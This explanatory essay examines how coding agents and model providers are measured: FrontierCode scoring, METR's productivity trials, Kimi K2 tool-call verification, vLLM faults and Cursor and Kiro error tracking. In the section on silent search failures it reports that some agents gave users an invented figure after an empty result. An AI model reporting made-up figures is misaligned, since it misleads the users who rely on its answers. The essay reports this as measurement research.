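Some checks are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tasks independently, gives the scoring rule for the 132 tasks of version 2.0 in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. A patch scores 0 if it fails any blocking check, and otherwise between 70% and 100%, depending on how many of the other checks it meets.

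In a task from the first version, the agent had to write one function to print every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the same message either way, but if somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file. A blocking check requires the whole warning to go through the function, so the patch scored 0, although it would have passed a test of the program's output.

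Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the number of blocking checks by 43%. Many of its checks concern thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%.

These scores are not completion rates. If P is the share of patches that pass every blocking check and S is the average score, then:

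0.7 × P ≤ S ≤ P

Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore have produced mergeable patches in 45.5% to 65% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 42.8% to 61%. Because these ranges overlap, GPT-6 Astra might have completed more tasks than Claude Opus 5.5 but lost points on style. The pass rate, which Lu and colleagues reported separately for the first version, is the better measure of completion.

FrontierCode comes closer than SWE-bench to measuring accepted work, but it relies on language models as judges. A judge's mistake about style can lower a patch's score by at most 30 points, while a mistake about a blocking check can take away the whole score. Lu and colleagues limit this risk by using ordinary tests for correctness wherever they can. The model that adapts the tests is a greater risk because it can also edit the agent's code and might fix a fault in the process. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6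 Luna to judge code quality and Claude Opus 5.5, which is also the benchmark's top scorer, to review patches suspected of copying a published solution.

Cognition tests its checks carefully. Each task's author tries to get a bad solution past them, writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether they reject it, and writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separate them. The company is less careful with its main accuracy claim. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports an 81% lower rate of false passes than one rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere reports 81% fewer errors of every kind than "other leading benchmarks", a much broader claim. It also gives no figure for how often the judge model agrees with a maintainer, and no equivalent of METR's 68%. FrontierCode still depends on maintainers' subjective preferences. It fixes one set of preferences per task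 and applies it to every agent, which is good for comparing agents but weaker evidence that a project would merge a given share of their work.

Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's new model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, the third-best of the eight models that Cognition later compared across the two versions. On version 2.0 the same model scored 23.9% and came sixth, so the new version did not improve its standing. The tasks are secret, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from inspecting the checks.

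### The developer trial of 2025

An agent can produce a change that a project accepts and still slow its user down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in a randomised trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they already intended to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading tools at the time.

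The table gives the results and those of a follow-up that began in August 2025, and applies each to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| Figure | Kind of value | Change in time with AI | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | Estimated | −24% | 46 min |
| Developers' belief after the trial | Estimated | −20% | 48 min |
| Trial result, early 2025 | Derived from recorded times | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 min |
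| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | Derived from recorded times | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 49 min |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | Derived from recorded times | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 58 min |

The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and their estimates barely changed after they did the work. Someone who has just finished a task with AI knows roughly how long it took, but can only guess how long it would have taken without AI, so any saving they report depends on that guess. Random assignment replaces the guess with the average time for similar tasks done without AI. Agents' forecasts of their own token use are also estimates, but they can be checked against the log at the end of the run.

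The slowdown surprised METR too, because the best models of early 2025 could pass the tests on 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues without help. The maintainer study helps explain the slowdown a little, since an agent that gets the main function right but leaves the tests, documentation and style to its user may save less time than one would expect from its score.

The trial shows that a sincere report of time saved can be badly wrong, even from an expert who has just done the work. But its figures can't be used to correct other reports. The 16 participants worked on code they knew very well, so their results are a poor guide for a beginner or someone starting a new project. The 39-point gap between belief and result was measured with the tools of early 2025, and the 19% slowdown doesn't describe present agents, which can do far more of a task without help.

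### Why nobody could simply repeat it

The follow-up was larger, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but METR (2026) considers its results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

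An invented example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial includes two that it helps and five that it doesn't, and the measured saving is only 14%, even though every time was recorded correctly.

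METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI. Some developers dropped tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how much time the first task had taken. An agent's log would record its wall-clock time, which isn't the same as the time the user spent on the task.

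METR believes AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup are more likely too low than too high. The data are only weak evidence for the size of the speedup, and the confidence intervals for both groups include zero.

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but respondents must again imagine how they would have done without it. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive data display that would never have been worth building by hand. This takes much less time than building it by hand, but the display may add little value. According to the investor network Angels Den, the median answers were a threefold gain in speed and a gain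 of 1.4 to 2 times in value. It also reports that only about 2% of the people invited by email replied.

Researchers can also infer productivity from output. In a July 2026 note listed in *Notas de investigación*, METR's index of its research notes, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. He starts from the company's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. The eightfold increase may come from good records, but the doubling is an estimate because it depends on an economic model of how merged code relates to useful research.

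The most promising fix is to give everyone the same task. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to give up AI. But the study compares only two models on a single task, so it can't show how long the work would have taken without either.

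## Kimi K2 across API providers: counting tool-call errors

We can also compare the companies that serve a model by giving them all the same task. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, so anyone may download and run it, but the hardware is expensive. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a minimum of 16 graphics processors for one standard setup. Many customers therefore rent the model through an API, the interface over which programs send requests and receive answers. Moonshot sells this access in competition with at least a dozen other providers.

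All the providers start from the same weights, but their customers can see very different tool errors. The weights only turn text into more text, and the provider's software handles the other steps. A chat template joins the conversation and the list of tools into one text for the model. The software then picks each new token, with a setting called the temperature controlling how random the choice is. Finally, a parser looks for a tool call in the model's output and converts it into a structured request. A fault in any of these steps can appear in the log as the agent's mistake.

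Customers often suspect that tool-call errors come from quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. In *Auto Exacto*, Oliva (2026) found no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls and more often traced the errors to parsers. Oliva works for OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests on to many providers and can compare the providers.

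### Replaying 4,000 requests

In 2025, after complaints about K2's tool calls, Moonshot AI published the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which tests providers with 4,000 fixed requests. Each request includes a conversation, sometimes with earlier tool calls, and a list of tools the model may use. Every tool has a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. The provider returns one response to each request, and the test compares it with the response from Moonshot's official service.

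EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the guide to another evaluation toolkit's version of the test, includes one of the requests. In it, a user is chatting about screenshots of wallpaper and a clothing shop, and the model can search the web or fetch a page. The official service answered without using either tool. If a provider's copy of the model runs a search, the test counts it as a deviation, even if the search is useful.

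The test measures single responses, not whole agent runs. It never executes the tool calls, so the model gets no results back. This makes providers easier to compare, because each gets the same history and an early mistake can't affect later requests. But the test can't show how much an error harms a run. Suppose an agent needs five tool calls and each has a 76% chance of being valid. If the chances are independent, only about 25% of runs will contain no invalid call (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). Many of the other runs might still succeed, since an agent that gets an error message can try again, as the airline's agent did with Mia Li's card.

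### Schema accuracy and trigger similarity

The test has two measures. Schema accuracy covers the form of the calls:

schema accuracy = responses with valid tool calls / responses with tool calls

A valid call names a tool from the request's list and gives arguments that fit its schema.

Trigger similarity covers the decision to call a tool at all. For each request, there are four possible outcomes:

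| | Official service calls a tool | Official service doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Provider calls a tool | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Provider doesn't | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Precision is the share of the provider's calls that the official service also made, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of the official service's calls that the provider also made, TP / (TP + FN). Trigger similarity is their harmonic mean, known as the F1 score:

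F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The bottom of the last fraction is simply the provider's calls plus the official service's calls. Moonshot considers a score above 80% acceptable for K2-0905, the September 2025 version of the model, and above 73% for K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers. These are some of its results from 15 November 2025:

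| Service | Model | Calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | K2-0905 | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | K2-0905 | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | K2-0905 | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% | At least 80% |
| Groq | K2-0905 | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | K2-0905 | 644 | 544 | 84.47% | 50.60% |
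| Moonshot AI (official) | K2 Thinking | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% | Reference |
| Chutes | K2 Thinking | 3,657 | 3,037 | 83.05% | 68.10% |

Groq has a perfect score on one measure and fails the other. Moonshot's table doesn't list the four outcomes, but they follow from the totals:

0.6952 = 2 × TP / (1,042 + 1,274), so TP ≈ 805

Groq therefore made about 805 calls that the official service also made, and 237 that it didn't. It missed 469, more than a third of the official calls. A customer who looked only at schema accuracy would have seen no errors. By contrast, Together called tools at about the right times, but 355 of its calls were invalid.

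Chutes failed by calling tools too often. The same calculation gives about 1,912 shared calls, 46 missed ones and 1,745 extra ones. Its score of 68.10% looks close to the 73% threshold, but it is hardly better than the score for calling a tool every time. A provider that did so in all 4,000 responses would get:

2 × 1,958 / (4,000 + 1,958) ≈ 65.7%

For K2-0905, which calls tools less often, the same behaviour would score only 48%. The two models' trigger similarities therefore can't be compared directly, and a score in the sixties is much worse for K2 Thinking than for K2-0905.

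### Three faults in vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is one engineer's account of using the test to find faults. vLLM is open-source software for running models, and many providers build on such software. When the engineer ran K2-0905 on it, only 248 responses contained a tool call, of which 218 were valid. The official service had made 1,286 calls in its run, all valid.

The largest fault was a missing marker at the end of the prompt, which Kimi's chat template should add to open the assistant's turn. vLLM has to request this marker through an option, but Kimi's software accepted the option without declaring it by name. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only declared options, so it dropped this one without an error message. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain prose instead of answering. The engineer found the cause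 by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending vLLM the finished text, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then declared the option.

Another fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. An assistant message that contains only a tool call has an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty text into a list holding one empty item. The template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list as code in the conversation history given to the model. Moonshot changed the template to accept both plain text and lists.

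The remaining fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 labels each call with an ID such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM found the tool's name by splitting the ID at the dot. Some conversations in the test contained IDs in a different style, such as `search:0`, and the model copied that style. When it wrote `search:2`, the parser found no dot, failed and discarded an otherwise correct call. Moonshot's official service avoids this by renaming all old IDs before passing them to the model, and Moonshot recommends that providers do the same. Moonshot has since corrected the IDs in the test itself, so the current version can no longer be used to check whether a provider renames them.

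None of these faults was in K2-0905's weights, but a tester who saw only the responses would have concluded that the model was bad at calling tools.

### An error rate that rose after the repair

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with tool calls | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid | 30 | 318 |
| Schema accuracy | 88% | 76% |
| Error rate | 12% | 24% |
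| Valid calls as a share of 4,000 requests | 5% | 25% |

The repair more than quadrupled the number of successful calls but also doubled the error rate. The text of the post gives 971 successes and 316 errors (1,287 calls), while its table gives 1,007 and 318 (1,325 calls). Because the totals differ, the figures in the text probably come from another run, but they give nearly the same schema accuracy.

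The error rate rose because its denominator includes only calls that the model made and the software recognised. Before the repair, about a thousand expected calls were missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The faulty system failed mostly by not calling tools, which the error rate doesn't count, so an agent could reach an error rate of zero by never calling a tool. The repaired system attempted many more calls, including difficult ones, and some were invalid.

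The engineer describes the first result as a success rate below 20%, rather than 88%, dividing the 218 valid calls by the more than 1,200 the model should have made. Both calculations are correct, but only the lower figure includes the calls the model failed to make.

The fault also lowered trigger similarity, which is an F1 score. With 248 calls against the 1,274 in Moonshot's November reference, the score would have been only 33% even if all 248 had matched. After the repair it was 83.57%, which corresponds to 1,086 shared calls, 239 extra and 188 missed.

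A better single number would be the share of requests where the official API made a tool call and the provider also made a valid one, because the denominator is the same for every provider. Moonshot doesn't publish this share, but its range can be estimated from the other numbers. Before the repair, it was at most 218 / 1,274, or 17%. After the repair, it was between 60% and 79%, a large improvement even at the low end. The low figure assumes that all 318 invalid calls were among the 1,086 requests where both made a call, which leaves 768 valid ones. The high figure assumes that as many of the valid calls as possible were among those requests. Groq's calls were all valid, so its share is 805 / 1,274, or 63%.

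The problem also affects statistics from real use. OpenRouter's *Tool Calling Accuracy* (2025) counts only requests that ended in a tool call, and defines accuracy as the share of these without an invalid choice of tool or a schema problem. A provider that rarely calls tools can therefore score well. Clark's *Provider Variance* describes a second measure that OpenRouter added, the share of requests with available tools in which the model called one. This share varied a good deal among providers of Kimi K2. Real traffic also makes providers harder to compare, because one provider's customers may use simpler tools than another's. OpenRouter gives its largest customers less weight and compares providers within a single app, but it still runs fixed benchmarks.

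### The ladder of tool failures

A tool call can fail at several stages, from never being made to running without error but doing the wrong thing.

| Failure | Example | Does the K2 Vendor Verifier detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| No call made | The user asks for today's news and the model answers from memory | Yes, through trigger similarity, if the official service made a call |
| Undeclared tool | The model calls an image generator that appears in the chat history but not in the current list | Yes, through schema accuracy |
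| Invalid arguments | The search tool needs a list of queries and gets a single number | Yes, through schema accuracy |
| Execution error | The model asks for a web page that no longer exists | No, because no tool runs |
| Valid call with the wrong effect | The agent cancels the wrong booking | No |

Most of the errors that remained after the vLLM repair seem to have been calls to undeclared tools. The image generator in the table is the engineer's own example. Execution errors appear only when tools really run, as in coding products such as Cursor. A valid call with the wrong effect leaves no error in the log, so testers have to find it in the records, as ThinkingBox does.

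An error rate can therefore fall because an agent makes fewer mistakes or because its mistakes now occur at a stage the rate doesn't cover. For example, a filter that forces the model to choose a declared tool would prevent all calls to undeclared ones. But if the model needed the missing image generator and called the search tool instead, schema accuracy would rise without the user getting an image.

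A missing call is also hard to explain from the response alone. The model may have chosen not to make one, the template may have garbled the prompt, the parser may have discarded a good call, or the provider may have had an outage. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that some providers returned a success code with an empty reply or an error message inside the reply. A program that checks only the success code would record that the model had answered without a tool.

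Task completion doesn't rise in proportion to the drop in tool errors either. When OpenRouter began steering requests away from providers with poor results, DeepSeek V3.2's tool error rate fell by 16%, and its score on a corrected set of τ²-Bench's airline tasks rose from 69% to 74%. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, errors fell by 36%, but the airline score rose by only two points. OpenRouter also considers speed and benchmark scores when steering requests, so the gains may not come from better tool calls alone.

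### Is the official service the right standard?

Trigger similarity measures how closely a provider's decisions to call tools match those of the official service, although nobody has checked whether the official service's decisions were good. If the official service searches the web for something the model already knows, a provider that skips the search loses points. A different model can lose many points without making a single formal error. FLock-io's *Vendor Verifier*, an adaptation of the test for other models, includes a sample comparison, possibly only illustrative, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 61% against the Kimi reference even though all 985 of its calls are valid.

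Resemblance to the official service is still the right test of whether a provider runs K2 correctly. The weights are the same, so a large deviation means that something else differs. It is hard to decide what counts as large, because the official service's own decisions vary between runs. Moonshot ran it several times and got an average F1 of 84% for K2-0905, with a low of 82.71%. For two runs of about 1,274 calls each, an F1 of 84% means that the decisions differed on roughly 400 of the 4,000 requests. Groq differed from the official service on about 700. That is clearly more than chance, but counting all 700 as Groq's errors would be wrong for more than half of them.

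K2 Thinking varied more, with an average of 76%, or about 940 changed decisions. NovitaAI scored 72.22%, missing the 73% threshold by less than a point. By a rough calculation, that is about the random error expected from 4,000 requests, so NovitaAI could have passed in another run. The gap between its score and the official average is harder to attribute to chance.

Schema accuracy has a different weakness, since it depends on the provider's software as well as the model. Moonshot's official service scores 100% with the help of a component called the Enforcer, which applies constrained decoding. At each step, it blocks every token that would lead to an undeclared tool, and it can enforce a schema in the same way. vLLM had no such component for Kimi K2 at the time. Among the 16 services tested with K2-0905, nine had a schema accuracy above 96%, six were between 71% and 76%, and Nebius was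 in between. Both vLLM and SGLang, a similar open-source program, were in the lower group. The gap suggests that this group scored lower because it lacked constrained decoding, not because the providers had damaged the model.

The distinction may not matter to a customer, because an invalid call is a nuisance whatever its cause. A comparison meant to judge the model should include only services that use constrained decoding or only services that don't.

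Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the result. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the test as a way to choose a provider and promotes Moonshot's own API on the same page. Half of the requests are public, along with the official responses, so a provider that doubts its score can check much of it. But a provider could recognise the public requests and send them to a better version of the model than its customers get. Clark doesn't believe that any of OpenRouter's providers has deliberately reduced quality.

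To allow for randomness when measuring deviation, Wu and colleagues at Tencent sent 12 prompts 50 times each to several providers of a DeepSeek model and compared how often each answer came back. The official service matched its own reference, but all six outside providers deviated from it. The size of the deviation had little to do with how well the providers did on a set of difficult science questions, so a provider can differ measurably from the official service without giving worse answers.

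Nobody can now repeat Moonshot's side of the comparison, because the company withdrew the K2 series from its API on 25 May 2026, according to its *Model List*. The weights and published responses are still available, but a provider that tests itself today is comparing its service with a snapshot from 2025.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier of 2026

Moonshot broadened the test when it released a newer model, Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, which the company calls the Kimi Vendor Verifier:

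| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Settings | Providers that accept a temperature or other setting the model shouldn't run with |
| OCRBench | Broken handling of images, in a test of about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing many kinds of image for the model |
| AIME2025 | Faults that appear only in long answers, including damage from quantization |
| Tool calls from the K2 Vendor Verifier | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong form |
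| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete coding runs |

The settings check comes first because wrong settings had caused a significant share of the odd benchmark results that users reported. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a check that sends the provider a trivial request with a forbidden temperature. The provider passes if it refuses with the proper error code. Timeouts and server failures count toward a separate error rate rather than as refusals or acceptances, so an unreliable provider can't pass by crashing.

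Only SWE-Bench tests an agent over a whole run, and Moonshot hasn't released that part because it depends on an isolated environment for running code. Outsiders can reproduce the single-response checks but not the test closest to an agent's real work. Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run the full set on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is too long for a check after every software update. Moonshot has asked for suggestions for lighter agent tests.

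Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. Such faults were still common in 2026. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) reports tests of the company's own serving software with several models. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 requests, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of those failures to its software, mostly because tool calls ended up in the model's reasoning text instead of the field for calls. A newer version reduced the failures to two, both in a task where the model asked a question instead of starting a search. gpt-oss-120b failed 14 of 48 requests on both versions, and NVIDIA attributed only two of those to its software.

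## Cursor and Kiro: tool errors in everyday use

Companies that sell coding agents see huge numbers of real tool calls on their customers' code, whereas Moonshot's test runs no tools and has no user waiting for the result. The companies usually have no reference answer or verifier for these calls. Two of these companies, Cursor and Kiro, have described how they find faults in them.

Most developers in METR's first trial used the code editor Cursor. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, renamed it Grok Build in late November 2026 and kept the agent harness. Kiro is Amazon's coding agent. Both companies report on their own products. Outsiders can check their reasoning but can't verify their counts, because neither company published the underlying logs.

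### Sorting errors by cause

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness* (2026), divide Cursor's failed tool calls into unknown and expected errors. An unknown error is one that fits none of the harness's categories. Cursor treats every unknown error as a bug in the harness, and an alert goes off when the unknown error rate for any tool passes a fixed threshold. Expected errors will always occur at some rate, and Cursor sorts them by cause:

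| Class | An error that would fit |
|---|---|
| Invalid arguments | The model tries to replace a line that isn't in the file |
| Unexpected environment | The model opens a file that the conversation mentions but that no longer exists |
| Provider error | An outside web search or image service is down |
| Timeout | A text search takes too long |
| User abort | The user stops a command |

Even with these classes, the cause of an error isn't always clear. A search may time out because the tool is slow, the project is enormous or the model wrote an inefficient query, and only the first is a bug.

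Cursor therefore compares the rate of each expected error with its usual level and sends an alert when the rate is well above it. It sets this baseline separately for each tool and model, because models make different mistakes. For example, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its own to replace one piece of text with another. Models from either company can use the other's method, but they make more mistakes with it.

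A shared baseline can hide a bug that affects one model, and it can shift when users change models. Suppose, as a made-up example, that searches time out in 0.5% of calls by model A and 2% of calls by model B, and that B makes 90% of the calls. The overall rate is 1.85%. If a bug tripled A's rate to 1.5%, the overall rate would rise only to 1.95%, which would be easy to miss. If users instead switched models until A made 90% of the calls, the overall rate would fall to 0.65% even though nothing had been fixed.

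Heule and Katz report that a "focused sprint" in early 2026 cut unexpected tool errors about tenfold, but they give neither the starting rate nor the final one. The number of unknown errors can fall because engineers fix a bug or because they create a new category for it. Nothing suggests that Cursor relied on new categories, but the tenfold figure can't rule it out.

The sprint also brought every tool to "at least 2 or often 3 9s of reliability", meaning at least 99%, and often 99.9%, of calls succeed. It is unclear whether the model's own mistakes count as failures. In Microsoft's ThinkingBox, 16% of Claude Opus 5's calls failed, so either Cursor's tools are much easier to use or its definition of failure is narrower.

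### How small error rates add up

The difference between 99% and 99.9% sounds trivial, but an agent makes many calls. If each call fails with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n calls is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With 50 calls, an error rate of 1% gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%, and an error rate of 0.1% gives 4.9%.

Real sessions can be longer than that. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The sessions contain 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 9 calls per prompt and 111 per session.

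| Number of calls | At least one error, at 1% | At least one error, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (average prompt in SWE-chat) | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 111 (average session in SWE-chat) | 67.2% | 10.5% |

These are the chances of an error, not of a failed task. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If a search service is down for one call, it is probably still down for the next, and a model that misuses a tool once tends to misuse it again.

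One error may also cause another, because the failed call stays in the conversation that the model reads at every later turn. Heule and Katz call this "context rot". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with a very simple task, in which models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. The researchers made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not, so this effect may be small in many current agents.

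Clustered errors affect fewer runs than the formula predicts, but each affected run has more of them. For example, 100 runs of 50 calls each, with an average error rate of 1%, would contain 50 errors. About 40 runs would have at least one error if the errors were independent, but at most ten would if the errors came in groups of five, each within a single run. An average error rate therefore doesn't show how many users had trouble.

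### Kiro's silent search failure

The first fault Kiro found produced no errors. Its agents often looked for files with patterns such as `*.py`. In many search tools, this pattern finds every Python file, including those in subfolders. Kiro's search tool needs `**/*.py` for that, but the tool's description didn't mention this. A search with the wrong pattern returned nothing, the log recorded a successful call, and the agent carried on as if the files didn't exist.

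Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* (2026) reports that 26.10% of patterns were wrong, affecting about 23% of sessions. Agents spent about five extra turns recovering from each failed search by reading files one at a time, trying other queries or looking through folders. After Kiro added one line to the tool's description, the share of wrong patterns fell to 0.30% and the share of affected sessions to less than 0.3%.

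The line addressed exactly this mistake, and a fall of almost 99% in wrong patterns in real use is hard to explain in any other way, although a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes, such as a new model. The benefit to users is less certain because Kiro doesn't report how many turns its agents took after the repair. If each wrong pattern still wasted five turns, the estimated average loss fell from 1.3 turns per search (0.261 × 5) to 0.015.

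Kiro's figures also suggest that the errors were clustered. If every session had included five searches and the errors had been independent, 78% of sessions would have been affected, but only 23% were. Some sessions probably had no searches, which would explain part of the gap.

This fault belongs on the ladder of tool failures with valid calls that have the wrong effect, which a tool error rate doesn't count. A pass rate wouldn't show it either if the agent eventually found the file and finished the task. Kiro found it by having a language model read thousands of sampled sessions a day and look for the causes of wasted work. The sample excludes users who have opted out of sharing their data, and enterprise customers are opted out by default.

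### Why agents miss errors that tools don't report

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke the tools of six models in tasks such as trading and booking travel. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. The 58.8% figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault.

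Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every tool result, but this did not change how often they noticed a fault. The result supports Kiro's decision to correct the tool's description rather than tell the agent to be more careful.

Kiro's agents at least had another way to find the files. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on live online services, where 94 of 192 runs ended with an empty result. The agents tried a different search term in only 11 of those runs, and none succeeded. In one case, the agents searched for "information security", "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service listed the field under "it". They had no list of accepted terms and no folders to look through. In 12% of the silent failures, the agent gave the user an invented figure. A fault that wastes five of a coding agent's turns can therefore prevent another agent from finding the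 correct answer.

### The rejected "cd" commands

Kiro's other fault did produce errors. Its shell tool rejects `cd` and requires the folder's name in a separate field, but agents wrote commands such as `cd src && npm test`, which moves to a folder and runs the tests there. They made this mistake in 3.46% of shell calls, affecting 18% of sessions. Every such call failed, and agents took 2.7 turns on average to recover.

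| | Silent search failure | Rejected "cd" commands |
|---|---|---|
| What the log recorded | Success | Error |
| Share of calls before the repair | 26.10% of searches | 3.46% of shell calls |
| Affected sessions before | About 23% | 18% |
| Extra turns per failure | About 5 | 2.7 |
| Repair | One line in the tool's description | The harness rewrites the command |
| Result after the repair | 0.30% of searches, measured | About 0% of these commands rejected, projected |

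The tool's description already covered the folder field, but the agents still used `cd`. Kiro therefore made the harness convert the command into the accepted form, run it and remind the agent of the right method. Kiro calls the result a projection. The harness now accepts these commands, so they probably won't be rejected. The number of turns saved is harder to predict, because a command that runs can still fail for another reason, and the conversion might go wrong on a complicated command.

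Like the Enforcer on Moonshot's official service, this repair can make the model look better than it is. The model may write `cd` as often as before, but those calls no longer count as errors.

Cursor's alerts might have missed both faults, because the searches produced no errors and the `cd` errors may have occurred at a steady rate, which a baseline treats as normal. Kiro's reading of whole sessions can find long-standing problems as well as the new ones that baselines are good at catching.

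### Keep rate and users' replies

To judge whether an agent has completed its task, Cursor uses two outside signals in place of a verifier.

The first is the keep rate, the share of an agent's proposed code changes that are still in the user's codebase after a fixed time:

keep rate = changes still present / changes proposed

A low keep rate can show that users had to correct the agent's work or ask it to try again. But users also delete good code when their plans change, and they keep bad code when they haven't looked at it.

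The SWE-chat data show how serious the second problem could be. In sessions where agents and people both wrote code, 55.9% of the agent's code reached a commit, a saved version of the project. In sessions where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, the share was 65.0%. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher figure may reflect less scrutiny by users. Code from those sessions also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as code that people and agents wrote together, so the less secure way of working would have looked better if judged by the keep rate alone.

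The keep rate also depends on how it is calculated. Across all sessions, 59.4% of the agents' code survived, or 65.4% excluding code that the agent itself replaced before the commit.

Over longer periods, such choices can even change the conclusion. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 215 projects after they had become part of the code, and repeated their analysis with different definitions, units and statistical methods. When they counted every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people or agents changed code by the agent Devin sooner than human code. Lines from the same project often change together, and once Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference. For agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot,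 the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

For Cursor's second signal, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a good sign, and pasting in an error message from a crashed program is a bad one. But a user may move on without noticing a mistake, or give up and write nothing. A correction doesn't always mean failure either. In SWE-chat, users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, yet a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

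Users' replies also depend on the difficulty of the task. O'Keefe and Volkov's *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (2026) describes a program that predicts whether a user will be satisfied. The user's reply was positive for 96% of the requests the program rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely. If these were the rates for easy and hard tasks, an agent given 80% easy tasks would score 91%, and an equally good agent given 50% easy tasks would score 83.5%.

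In the terms used for Mia Li's run, the keep rate is a derived value for how much code remained, but only an estimate of how many tasks were completed, because nobody recorded whether each one was. Users' replies also give only an estimate of task completion, for the same reason.

### Live experiments

Both signals are more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for measuring how often one version succeeds. In a live experiment, Cursor gives different users different versions of the harness at the same time. If it assigns the versions at random, each should get about the same share of hard tasks and careless users, so the difference between their scores is easier to trust.

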